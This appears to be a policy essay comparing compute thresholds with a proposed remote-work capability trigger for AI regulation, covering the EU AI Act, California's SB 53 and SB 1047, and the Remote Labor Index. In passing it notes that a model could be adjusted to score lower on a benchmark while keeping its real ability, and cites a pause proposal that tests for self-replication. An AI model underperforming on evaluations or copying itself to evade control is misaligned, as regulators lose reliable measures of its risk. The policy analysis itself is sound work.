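# Benchmarking AI systems against remote human workers as a capability trigger for AI regulation

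## How AI laws use compute thresholds, and where they fall short

Governments that want to regulate only the most powerful AI systems need a rule for identifying them. Most AI laws that single out the most capable models use a compute threshold, which is based on the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. One proposed alternative is a remote-work trigger, under which legal duties would begin when an AI system can do the kind of paid work that clients buy on websites such as Upwork about as well as the freelancers who do it now. This is a type of capability trigger, a rule that imposes duties when a system shows a stated level of ability. The case for testing ability directly rests largely on what compute thresholds miss.

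### Triggers and the unit of compute

A regulatory trigger determines which companies a law covers, and a legislature can change it separately from the duties those companies face. The EU's Digital Services Act, for instance, puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. The user count is a simple way to select platforms for closer scrutiny, though crossing the threshold does not itself make a platform dangerous. The risk assessments that the law then requires examine each platform in more detail.

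*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues for doing the same with AI models. It divides the design of such a rule into five questions: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, what measurable feature those models share, what value of that feature marks the start of concern, and what to require above that value. In current AI laws, the feature is training compute and the value is the threshold figure written into the law.

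Training a model means running large amounts of data through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its predictions improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Because training compute is a total and not a speed, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare it to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler use the example of an Nvidia A100, an AI chip that performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. At that rate, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 1,000 of these chips a year, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 10,000 chips the same time.

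Counting chips and hours is one way to estimate the figure. The other starts from the model itself, as Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, explain. A common rule of thumb for language models is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Developers split training text into word fragments called tokens. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold in European law.

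### The lines in force

The first compute threshold in government policy was in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office. The main thresholds now in force are in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53.

The EU's AI Act places heavier duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". This class covers models with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes a model has once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Formally, then, the threshold is a proxy for capability. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It may then argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can reject that argument, and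 can also use other criteria to designate a model below the threshold. Providers of models in the class must evaluate them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and the hardware it runs on.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. The changes, largely a response to late technical standards and late national preparations, postponed rules for AI systems in high-risk uses. The compute threshold is still 10^25 in the marked-up text of Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI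 models, block market access* (2026).

California's threshold is ten times higher. SB 53, as signed in September 2025 and reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who trains one, called a frontier developer, must publish a short transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

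The law places additional duties on frontier developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The framework must describe the developer's capability thresholds, meaning the levels of ability at which it would treat a model as potentially catastrophic. The law sets the compute and revenue thresholds but lets each developer choose its own capability thresholds.

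New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). California's law may change. In August 2026 OpenAI called for amendments that would expand its safeguards (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must also recommend whether to change the definition of a frontier model. It has to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. These considerations all favour a compute threshold, and anyone proposing a different trigger in California would have to address them.

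### Why regulators chose compute

Training compute is a proxy for a model's ability, and so for the harm it could cause. Researchers trained many models of different sizes and found that as compute grows, together with data and parameters, a model's loss (the error in its predictions) falls along a fairly smooth curve. Such patterns are called scaling laws. Models with lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks. More able models are more useful to someone who wants to do harm, and people rely on them more widely, so their failures do more damage.

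Other quantities track risk as well as compute does, or better, and Heim and Koessler's argument for compute depends at least as much on how easy it is to administer. Compute is a single number that a company can calculate cheaply. The company can also estimate it before training starts, because runs that use millions of dollars of chip time are planned in advance. Regulators can therefore attach duties to the training itself, such as protection against theft. A cloud provider can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model or its data. Cost also rises with compute. At the paper's 2024 prices, the final training run alone cost about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, so thresholds at these levels kept university groups and most start-ups out of scope.

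Their point about evasion matters for any capability trigger. A developer who wants to stay under a compute threshold has to train a smaller model, which will be weaker if the methods are the same. A threshold based on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule used to compare systems, is easier to evade. The developer might adjust the model to score lower on that test while losing little of its real ability.

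Even so, Heim and Koessler defend compute only as an "initial filter". They argue that a crude proxy for risk can justify cheap duties that the regulator can later lift, such as notification, testing and a few precautions. Costly safeguards should depend on a more direct measure of risk, such as an evaluation of what the model can do.

When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53, in September 2024, he asked whether a law should consider the cost and number of computations at all, or a system's actual risks instead. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion piece written in reply, argued that without a filter, every new model would need expensive tests for dangerous abilities. It said thousands of those tests would be on models that could not plausibly be dangerous, and the largest companies would be best able to pay for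 them. This objection is strong against a rule that tests every model, but much weaker against one that tests only the models already picked out by compute or some other easily measured sign.

### Where the measure slips

Using compute to estimate risk relies on three links, from compute to loss, from loss to ability, and from ability to harm. Heim and Koessler grant that none of these links is tight and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. The errors compound. If, for illustration, each link were a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to harm, the correlation between the two would be about 0.5. Testing ability directly removes the first two links but leaves the third, which also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself.

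Developers keep finding algorithms that get the same performance from fewer operations, which weakens the link between compute and capability. Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that, for language models and image classifiers, these improvements are equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. At that pace, the gain over three years is sixteenfold, so an ability that once took 10^26 FLOP would take about 6 × 10^24, below both the Californian and the European thresholds. The estimates are a few years old, and the current rate may be quite different, but any steady gain would eventually bring a given ability below a fixed threshold.

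Lowering a compute threshold over time could catch more models with dangerous abilities, but it would also cover more small developers. Even a fixed threshold gradually takes in smaller and poorer developers, because the computing a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years, according to a finding cited by Heim and Koessler. The same threshold can therefore miss a dangerous ability and still cover a small firm. The European Commission can change its threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, whereas California's Department of Technology can only send recommendations to the legislature.

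A further problem is that much of a model's ability now comes from outside pre-training, the first and traditionally the largest training run. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute. They noted that later fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much, but acknowledged that improvements after pre-training could raise ability as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in compute would. Their advice is now outdated. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses pre-training compute as its example of how a proxy can go wrong, because reinforcement learning and run-time compute have become more important. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, a model tries tasks and is adjusted according to how well it did. Run-time compute is the computing a model uses while it works on a problem, and working longer can produce a better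 answer.

SB 53 expressly counts the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the AI Act counts cumulative training compute, but neither counts the compute used to run a model. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) argue in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that developers can, within limits, use less compute to train a model and more to run it, producing an equally capable system that stays below the threshold. Both laws' counts also leave out the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a way to act on a computer. Two companies could therefore start from the same model, with the same FLOP figure, and sell products that differ considerably in what they can do.

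Even a perfect count of operations would not show which tasks a model can do. Loss falls smoothly as compute rises, but particular skills may improve abruptly. Pistillo and colleagues recount that early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and that performance jumped well above chance at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement. They may be right, but this makes little difference to a regulator, because a nearly correct sum is still wrong and the operation count did not indicate when the answers would become usable.

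A compute threshold can cover a very large model that is harmless and miss a small one that specialised training data has made dangerous in its own field. California's legislature acknowledged in the opening findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risk in future and may then require another law.

Laws still use crude proxies because, as Brundage and colleagues explain, these are easier to administer and communicate, and a company can predict whether it will be covered. A capability trigger is somewhat less convenient but examines the model more closely. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what the test contains.

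### Benchmarks and paid work

Many familiar benchmarks resemble school exams. One of the best known, Massive Multitask Language Understanding, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Such tests are cheap to run and mark, but their scores are hard to interpret outside the test. A score of 85% does not correspond to any particular job, and legislators have no natural point at which to set a legal threshold.

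On online contracting platforms, a client posts a brief that describes the work and usually includes a budget, a deadline and any files the freelancer will need. Freelancers respond with a proposal and a fixed or hourly price, and the client chooses one. On a fixed-price job, the client typically pays the platform in advance, and the platform holds the money. The freelancer does the work on their own computer and sends back the deliverable, such as a logo, a cleaned-up spreadsheet, a translated manual or a working web page. The client can accept it or ask for changes. Once the client accepts, the platform releases the payment, minus its fee. If the two sides can't agree, there is normally a dispute procedure. A finished job therefore leaves a record of what the client asked for, how much they paid and whether they accepted the work.

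## What a remote-work trigger would say, and the argument for it

A remote-work trigger would turn the records of finished freelance jobs into a legal test: give an AI system the brief and files from each job, and find out whether a client would have taken what it produced. No law or published proposal appears to set out such a rule in full. The clause below is a reconstruction, which follows the method of existing tests of AI on paid work:

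> This Act applies to an AI system that completes at least [X]% of a representative sample of [paid remote projects] to a standard that [a reasonable client] would accept, at a cost of no more than [Y] per project, when [the tester] runs it with [a stated scaffold and budget].

### What each blank decides

The percentage X determines how early the law applies. The existing test closest to the clause is the Remote Labor Index, which the data company Scale AI and the research non-profit Center for AI Safety built from real remote-work projects in many sectors. Its main result is the automation rate, the share of projects on which judges find the AI's work at least as good as the paid professional's. The best system scored 2.5% when the index came out. The Center for AI Safety's later *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Anthropic's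 Opus 4.8, and 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5. The law would cover all three models if X were 5, only Fable 5 if X were 10, and none of them if X were 50.

X also needs a unit, such as the share of jobs completed or the share of their total value. If a sample holds 80 small jobs at $50 each and 20 large ones at $1,000 each, a system that does all the small jobs and none of the large ones completes 80% of the jobs but only 17% of the work by value.

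The description of the projects determines which abilities count. A sample limited to software would probably trigger the law on a very different date from one that included architecture, video and music. Whether adequate work counts depends on the acceptance standard. Clients often accept worse work than the best freelancer would have delivered, so "a client would accept it" is an easier test than the Remote Labor Index's "at least as good as the professional's".

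The right cost limit depends on what the law is for. A system that uses $10,000 of computing to make a $200 logo doesn't threaten designers, so a law about jobs would set Y at or below the price a freelancer charges. A law about dangerous abilities would set Y much higher or omit the limit, because someone who wants to do serious harm may pay far more than a client would, and what costs $10,000 this year may be much cheaper in a year or two.

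The remaining blanks specify who runs the test and how hard they try to get the system's best performance. This effort, called elicitation, includes the choice of scaffold, budget and prompting, and it can change the result a good deal. The Center for AI Safety ran its newer models with stronger scaffolding than before, so part of the rise in scores may come from the scaffold. If one company trains a model that scores 4% and another builds a scaffold that takes it to 12%, a law that sets X at 10 has to specify which company owes the duties. The word "system" in the clause suggests the company that built the scaffold, though only the company that trained the model can retrain it or guard the original against theft.

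### Where the idea comes from

People who want to restrain AI have wanted a limit on ability for several years, but have mostly proposed limits on compute. *Taking control* (2023) proposed two compute thresholds, a "danger threshold" above which governments would regulate AI development and a higher "moratorium threshold" above which they would forbid it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, and the four that give figures all give them in units of computing. *The Closing Window* (2026), a more recent plan for stopping dangerous AI development, also relies on a compute threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, states a preference for limiting training by what the finished system can do, but instead bans training above 10^24 FLOP because nobody can confidently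 predict a new system's abilities before training it.

The same wish comes up on AI-safety forums. In discussions of a ban on smarter-than-human AI, some contributors prefer to define such AI by cognitive performance, partly because the public understands "smarter than a human" but not a FLOP figure. They generally concede that a performance-based definition is harder to pin down and so harder to enforce. Another forum proposal, a conditional pause, would stop development only once a model reached a set result in tests of ability. One version from 2023 tests whether a model can copy itself and keep running without help, and suggests a pause when it can do 80% of the necessary subtasks with 80% reliability. That rule has almost the same form as the model clause, but its tasks were chosen because they are dangerous rather than because anyone pays for them.

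ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligent AI, has come closer to putting a benchmark into law. Its plan *A Narrow Path* aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. According to *Note 1* (2024), a critique of the plan, one of the plan's four safety conditions is a limit on the general intelligence of AI systems. ControlAI's policy brief *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes that a national regulator oversee models above "certain compute thresholds and general intelligence benchmarks". The brief would require a training licence from 10^25 FLOP, but it names no benchmark. A safety board would define the thresholds and capabilities later. A remote-work score could serve as the benchmark, though the brief does not suggest one.

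Other proposals refer to human ability without turning it into a test of paid work. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) would make developers of highly general, capable and autonomous AI pay for any harm it causes, even if they were not at fault. This strict liability would not apply to developers of "weak" systems, roughly those below human expert level at their tasks, or to developers who stay under a compute threshold. A US bill, summarized by the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders in its *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, would ban AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across many tasks. *A proposal to prevent job losses from AGI*, a blog post, is closer in purpose to a remote-work trigger. It would have governments score new AI systems for generality and block the release of any that score too high, much as they set pollution standards for car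 engines. But the scores would come from existing measures of adult cognition rather than from work people are paid to do.

The closest thing to a written remote-work trigger is in a proposed California ballot measure. *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (Oldham, 2026) would create a commission to set a "Frontier Capability Threshold" and review it at least once a year. The commission would have to consider the level at which AI can "substitute for human cognitive labor across professional domains", as shown by licensing exams, "standardized professional tasks" or similar measures. A bank of freelance projects would fit that description. The commission would also have to publish its tests before applying them to any company. Until it had done this work, an interim rule would treat a system as meeting the threshold if it met any one of three conditions: training compute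 above 10^26 FLOP, passing scores on professional exams in three fields out of five, or more than 48 hours of autonomous work on complex tasks. The law would apply only to companies with large AI operations in California.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft for the UK, treats paid work by AI as a source of risk. It would require ministers to restrict improvements in certain "precursor skills", including the ability to obtain money or carry out "revenue-generating activity" with little human involvement, on a large enough scale to acquire infrastructure, services or staff. Ministers could set test scores that count as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, of a material improvement. An AI system that earned a steady income on an online contracting platform would show some of this skill. Completing a project from a ready-made brief shows less of it, because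 the system has not found the client or controlled the payment. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill as a private member's bill, a type that rarely becomes law, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government will not support it.

### Four meanings of "equivalent"

In this phrase, ControlAI puts benchmarks beside compute thresholds without saying how the two would combine. A work score could be "equivalent" to a compute threshold in four ways, and the choice changes which companies the law covers.

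| Meaning | Large model, low score | Small model, high score | Who must take the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute for compute | Outside the law | Inside the law | Any developer that might reach X |
| Additional route to coverage | Inside the law | Inside the law | Developers below the compute threshold |
| Score calibrated to catch the same models | Outside the law, but rare at first | Inside the law, but rare at first | Any developer that might reach X |
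| Second-stage test after a compute filter | Light duties only | Outside the law | Developers above the compute threshold |

A substitute leaves the regulator without a cheap way to decide which developers must take the test. Either every developer pays for a test, or the regulator selects developers by some other measure, such as revenue or number of users.

Meeting any one condition of Oldham's interim rule is enough for a model to be covered, so adding the rule can only widen coverage. This helps with small but dangerous models but gives no relief to developers of large, harmless ones. The regulator would also need a way to find the small models. It could, for instance, ask developers to declare a score whenever they advertise a product as able to do freelance work, or test systems that customers have reported.

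Calibration is probably the least useful of the four. The regulator would test a range of models whose training compute it knows, and choose the X that best separates those above 10^26 FLOP from those below. As training methods improve, however, a given score takes less compute, so the regulator would have to keep raising X to catch the same models. The trigger would then amount to a compute threshold, with the same faults, at much greater expense. The earlier automation rates that the Center for AI Safety lists are also too close together to sort models by size: 1.25% for Gemini 3 Pro, 2.08% for Grok 4, 2.5% for GPT-5.2 and 4.17% for Opus 4.6.

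If used as a second-stage test, the work score would apply only to models that had already crossed a compute threshold. This fits Heim and Koessler's scheme, since they think regulators cannot yet run capability evaluations easily or early enough to use them as the first filter. It would keep testing costs down but leave models below the threshold untested.

### The argument in five premises

The case for a remote-work trigger rests on five premises:

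1. Legal duties should follow what a system can do.
2. Paid remote work is a broad sample of what can be done through a computer.
3. Payment and acceptance supply a standard from outside the AI industry.
4. Testers can measure the score reliably.
5. Developers and regulators know the score in time to act.

The claim about breadth is somewhat plausible at first glance. *Law-Following AI* describes AI agents as systems that can do many of the things people do on a computer, such as navigating the internet, dealing with others online and writing software, and clients pay freelancers for much of the same work. How testers choose and mark the projects determines whether an actual sample is broad, its standard independent and its score reliable. The claims about duties and timing are more basic, because any capability trigger depends on them.

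### Whether duties should follow ability

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds when they decide whether a model needs more safeguards, because capabilities are a better guide to risk than compute and easier to evaluate than risk itself. Ideally a regulator would limit risk directly, as some industries do. In US aviation, for example, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Estimates of risk from AI are still far too unreliable for that. Most companies already claim to use capability thresholds in a similar way. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, covers 12 company policies, most of which compare test results with thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

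This is good support for capability triggers in general, but weaker support for one based on remote work. Koessler and colleagues would work backwards from harm. A regulator or company would decide how much risk is acceptable, trace how AI could cause the harm, and find the level of ability at which the risk becomes too great. This process could produce a threshold for help with biological weapons, but it could produce one like "20% of freelance projects" only if someone first showed how ordinary work connects to the harm.

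A remote-work trigger takes less argument to justify in a law about lost work than in one about catastrophes. An AI system that does a freelancer's job acceptably and at a lower price has most of what it takes to displace that freelancer. Oldham's measure lists workforce displacement first among the harms it would address, and the trigger's premise looks sound for a law of that kind.

Ability is also the wrong basis for some duties. A mediocre model with 500 million users may do more damage when it fails than a brilliant one with a thousand, and Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with user numbers to cover the most widely used models. Other duties, such as protection against theft during training and a ban on dangerous training runs, have to apply before the ability exists.

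### Whether the score arrives in time

Before a training run starts, developers know roughly how much compute it will take. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists physical evidence that an inspector could examine, including operations per second, memory and the connections between devices. Monitoring compute can also reveal quite small projects. The *International Agreement* would start monitoring training runs at 10^22 FLOP, which takes about a week on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

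A work score can be measured only once there is a trained model to test. To verify the score, an outsider needs access to the model, a set of projects the model was not trained on, and people qualified to judge the results. A cloud provider can confirm how much compute a customer used, but it normally has none of these.

The test also costs more than adding up chip hours, but the difference is trivial for a large developer. If three judges each spend half an hour on each of 200 projects, at $50 an hour, the judging costs $15,000, plus the cost of running the system. By comparison, Heim and Koessler estimated that a final training run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million. For a university group that spent $50,000 on its model, the test would be a serious expense.

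Predictability is the more important difference. A developer chooses how much compute to use, so it can plan a training run that stays just below a compute threshold. It has to wait to see its model's work score, so under a trigger based on that score it might begin training believing that the law won't apply and find out months later that it does.

How much the timing of a score matters depends on the duty it triggers. A score that is ready shortly before release would be early enough for California's transparency and incident reports. The EU requires early notice, which a score could prompt only if it were forecast. A ban on training is the hardest case, because by the time a test shows that a system should not have been trained, its developer has built it and may already be using it internally.

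Supporters of capability triggers can reply that developers need not wait for training to end, because they could test the checkpoints (copies of the model) they save along the way. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, written as a company safety policy, provides for evaluations during development as well as before deployment. For a remote-work trigger, a developer might test a checkpoint on 50 projects each time training compute doubled.

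Testing checkpoints during training would help less than it seems to. A checkpoint from pre-training would probably score close to zero, because much of a model's ability to use tools and follow a long brief comes from later stages. Tests during reinforcement learning would be more informative, but by then the model is already worth stealing. Results from small samples can also be misleading. A checkpoint that would complete 10% of projects in the long run has about a one-in-nine chance of completing two or fewer out of 50.

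Forecasting from earlier models is more promising. METR's framework commits the company to developing scaling laws that predict how much training compute its models would need to exceed the capability thresholds. A regulator could use the same method to convert a work score into a compute figure for each developer, then correct the figure after every test. The developer could plan around this figure, which would fall as its training methods improved.

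The *International Agreement* expresses doubt that anyone can predict abilities confidently, but it covers systems that might be catastrophic, where a single missed ability could be enough. An average over hundreds of ordinary projects should be easier to predict, because surprises in one kind of work partly cancel surprises in another. The published results are mildly encouraging. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 4.17% on the Remote Labor Index and Opus 4.8 scored 8.3%. Another doubling would have put Fable 5 at 16.6%, and it scored 15.8%. However, three points chosen after the event prove very little, and the scaffolding changed along the way.

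A regulator can allow for bad forecasts by setting X below the level that worries it. METR's framework does this, setting scores conservatively because simple benchmarks are only a rough proxy for risky capabilities. The margin depends on how far scores can jump. Between two rounds of results from the Center for AI Safety, the top automation rate rose from 4.17% to 15.8%, a factor of 3.8. If a legislature expected jumps of that size and wanted duties to begin before any system reached 20%, it would have to set X at about 5%. Developers could then fairly complain that the law covered many systems well before those systems reached the level of concern.

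Margins and forecasts work better if the first duties are light. A compute threshold could require notice and basic security from the start of training, and the work score could later be used to determine whether the developer has further duties. A late score would then do limited damage, because the model would have had some protection in the meantime. This arrangement would not help if the remote-work trigger were supposed to stop training by itself.

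Late information can also be an advantage, because early rules cannot anticipate everything that happens after release. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* warns that dangerous capabilities may become apparent only once a system is in use, though it concludes that regulation should begin before development. If another company builds a better scaffold for a model six months after release, the model's training compute stays the same, but its work score may double. A regulator would find that out only by testing again, so the clause would need another blank for how often to repeat the test.

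## Laws, contracts and company policies that already use performance as a trigger

No jurisdiction seems to regulate AI systems by how much paid work they can do. But lawmakers, a US president and some AI companies have written rules that take effect when a system performs at a certain level, and a remote-work trigger would have many of the same problems. An early example is a California bill that never became law.

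### California's benchmark clause

SB 1047, the vetoed forerunner of SB 53, originally had both a compute threshold and a capability trigger. The April 2024 text, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (Wiener, Roth and Stern, 2024), covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as any model trained with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" compared with a model trained with over 10^26 operations in 2024. The bill based this comparison on benchmarks commonly used in the field to measure the general performance of leading models.

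This additional route to coverage accounted for improvements in training methods. If a developer in 2027 could get the same results with a tenth of the compute, the law would still have applied to its model. But the bill named no benchmarks and gave no rule for combining results, so it was unclear whether it would have covered a model that beat the 2024 standard in coding and fell short of it in legal work.

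The developer had to judge this for itself, but the wording deals with the problem of timing. A developer can form a reasonable expectation before training, and a court can decide later whether the expectation was reasonable. The drafters of a remote-work trigger could use the same phrase to cover any system whose developer should expect it to complete X% of projects.

The words "in 2024" also keep the standard fixed, so cheaper and cheaper models reach it. Without a year, the standard would rise as methods improved, because a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2030 will probably be much better than one trained with the same compute in 2024. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an official analysis of the March version, reports that Wiener had agreed to strike the words from the definition's first paragraph. The April text keeps them only in the benchmark paragraph.

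Before training a covered model, the developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol with tests for hazardous capabilities, such as helping someone make a weapon that causes mass casualties. A developer could also use benchmarks to claim an exemption from these duties, by comparing its model with one outside the law that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities. It had to certify, under penalty of perjury, that its own model would score lower on every relevant benchmark and have no greater general capability. If it made an honest mistake, it could still comply by reporting the error within 30 days of finishing training and switching the model off until it met the other duties. A low score on a remote-work benchmark could similarly exempt a large but mediocre model from heavier duties.

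In June 2024 Wiener removed the benchmark clause and limited the bill to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in compute. Critics had worried that the clause would gradually cover smaller models, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. Amendments that month also removed the exemption, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). From 2027 a new state body could have changed the operation threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million minimum.

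Mowshowitz (2024), in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, objected that the law would now grow weaker over time instead of stricter, as chips got cheaper and algorithms improved. Suppose that $100 million bought 10^26 operations in 2024, which fits the estimates of $70 million to $110 million that Mowshowitz quotes. If computing per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, the same money would buy about 2.7 × 10^26 operations by 2027. If algorithmic gains are also worth a doubling every nine months, those operations would be equivalent to roughly 4.3 × 10^27 operations with 2024 algorithms. A developer could then stay outside the law with about 43 times the effective compute of the original threshold.

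One reader replied to the post that "mildly weakened" was a fairer description, since the bill still covered the companies most likely to reach dangerous abilities first. The reader is probably right about the first few years, but less so about later ones.

A remote-work trigger with a fixed X would behave like the deleted clause. If X is 10% of freelance projects, a small company will one day reach it with a modest model, and legislators will get the same complaint Wiener did. They could respond by adding a revenue floor or raising X over time. Either change would be reasonable if the worry is about the first systems to reach a given level, because nobody yet knows what they will do, but not if systems at that level stay dangerous after they become common.

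### The EU's capability test

The EU has a capability test in force, although it relies mostly on compute in practice. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the assessor evaluates a model's "high impact capabilities" with suitable technical tools, "including indicators and benchmarks", and exceeding the compute threshold creates only a presumption that a model has such capabilities. The Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

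Holistic AI's *Annex XIII* gives the criteria for that decision. Some are technical, such as the number of parameters and the size of the data set. Others concern reach, and the Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. The annex also lists benchmarks and evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without more training, how autonomously it works and which tools it can use.

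Freelance projects test most of these things at once, so the Commission could probably consider a work score without any change to the Act. It also has the power to supplement the benchmarks by delegated act. According to a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the law, benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk, in the text that Holistic AI reproduces. That condition would be harder to meet, because a score drawn from many kinds of paid work plausibly predicts generality, but someone would still have to show that it predicts risk.

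Under the Commission's guidelines, the presumption also puts the burden on the provider to show that a model above 10^25 FLOP lacks high-impact capabilities, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains. For a model below the threshold, the Commission has to show that the model has them. A provider might submit a low remote-work score to get its model out of the class, and the Commission might cite a high one to bring in a model below the threshold.

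Progress on official capability criteria has been slow. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (February 2026) described an internal Commission note that gave priority to reviewing the compute threshold and moved the systemic-risk criteria down the list. It was unclear whether the Commission still meant to adopt the criteria that year.

### A formula for high-impact capabilities

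In 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published six studies by outside experts on subjects ranging from compute to the number of users (AI Watch, 2025). *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) is the most relevant to a capability trigger. It shows in some detail how a regulator could turn a phrase in a statute into a number, though it does not represent the Commission's position.

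The Act defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. To measure this, Hobbhahn and colleagues combine existing benchmarks, four in their worked example: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions with ten options), GPQA-diamond (questions that can take a human expert more than 30 minutes), the hardest level of the mathematics set MATH, and the coding test HumanEval. They collect the scores of more than 30 models and apply principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so this combination is a rough measure of general ability. To score a new model, the regulator writes each benchmark result as a fraction between 0 and 1, multiplies it by that benchmark's weight (3.27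 for GPQA-diamond, 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 2.30 for the MATH questions and 1.98 for HumanEval), adds up the four products and subtracts 5.25.

The threshold is the score of a reference model that the regulator considers borderline. In the example, this is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scores 0.99. A model with 70% on MMLU-Pro, 45% on GPQA-diamond, 50% on MATH-level-5 and 90% on HumanEval scores about 0.97 and stays outside the class. One more percentage point on GPQA-diamond would raise its score to 1.01 and bring it into the class.

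The regulator could run the benchmarks in stages. A model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests. One that passed would go on to the science and mathematics questions, with illustrative cut-offs of 40% and 45%, and only models that cleared those would take the rest, including more expensive tests of software engineering and machine-learning work. Replacing compute thresholds leaves open which developers must have their models tested, and staged testing is a practical way to decide. A remote-work trigger could also start with cheap exams and use the freelance projects only for models that do well on them.

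The freelance projects would exceed the study's cost guideline, which treats a benchmark as too expensive if running it on a comparable model costs more than $1,000, or if one skilled person needs more than three days to set it up and run it. Judging 200 projects at the rates assumed earlier costs $15,000. For costly benchmarks, the study recommends a smaller sample, such as 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs. But judging 50 freelance projects would still cost $3,750, and so small a sample gives a noisy score. A regulator that wants to test real work will have to spend more than the guideline allows, which seems fair if only a handful of models reach that stage.

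Scores on a work test, however, have further to rise before they reach the ceiling. The study proposes dropping a benchmark once the three best models are within one percentage point of its ceiling, and in 2025 it described MMLU-Pro and HumanEval as probably close to that point already. It also recommends reviewing the benchmarks and thresholds every six months. The top automation rate on the Remote Labor Index is 15.8%, far below its ceiling.

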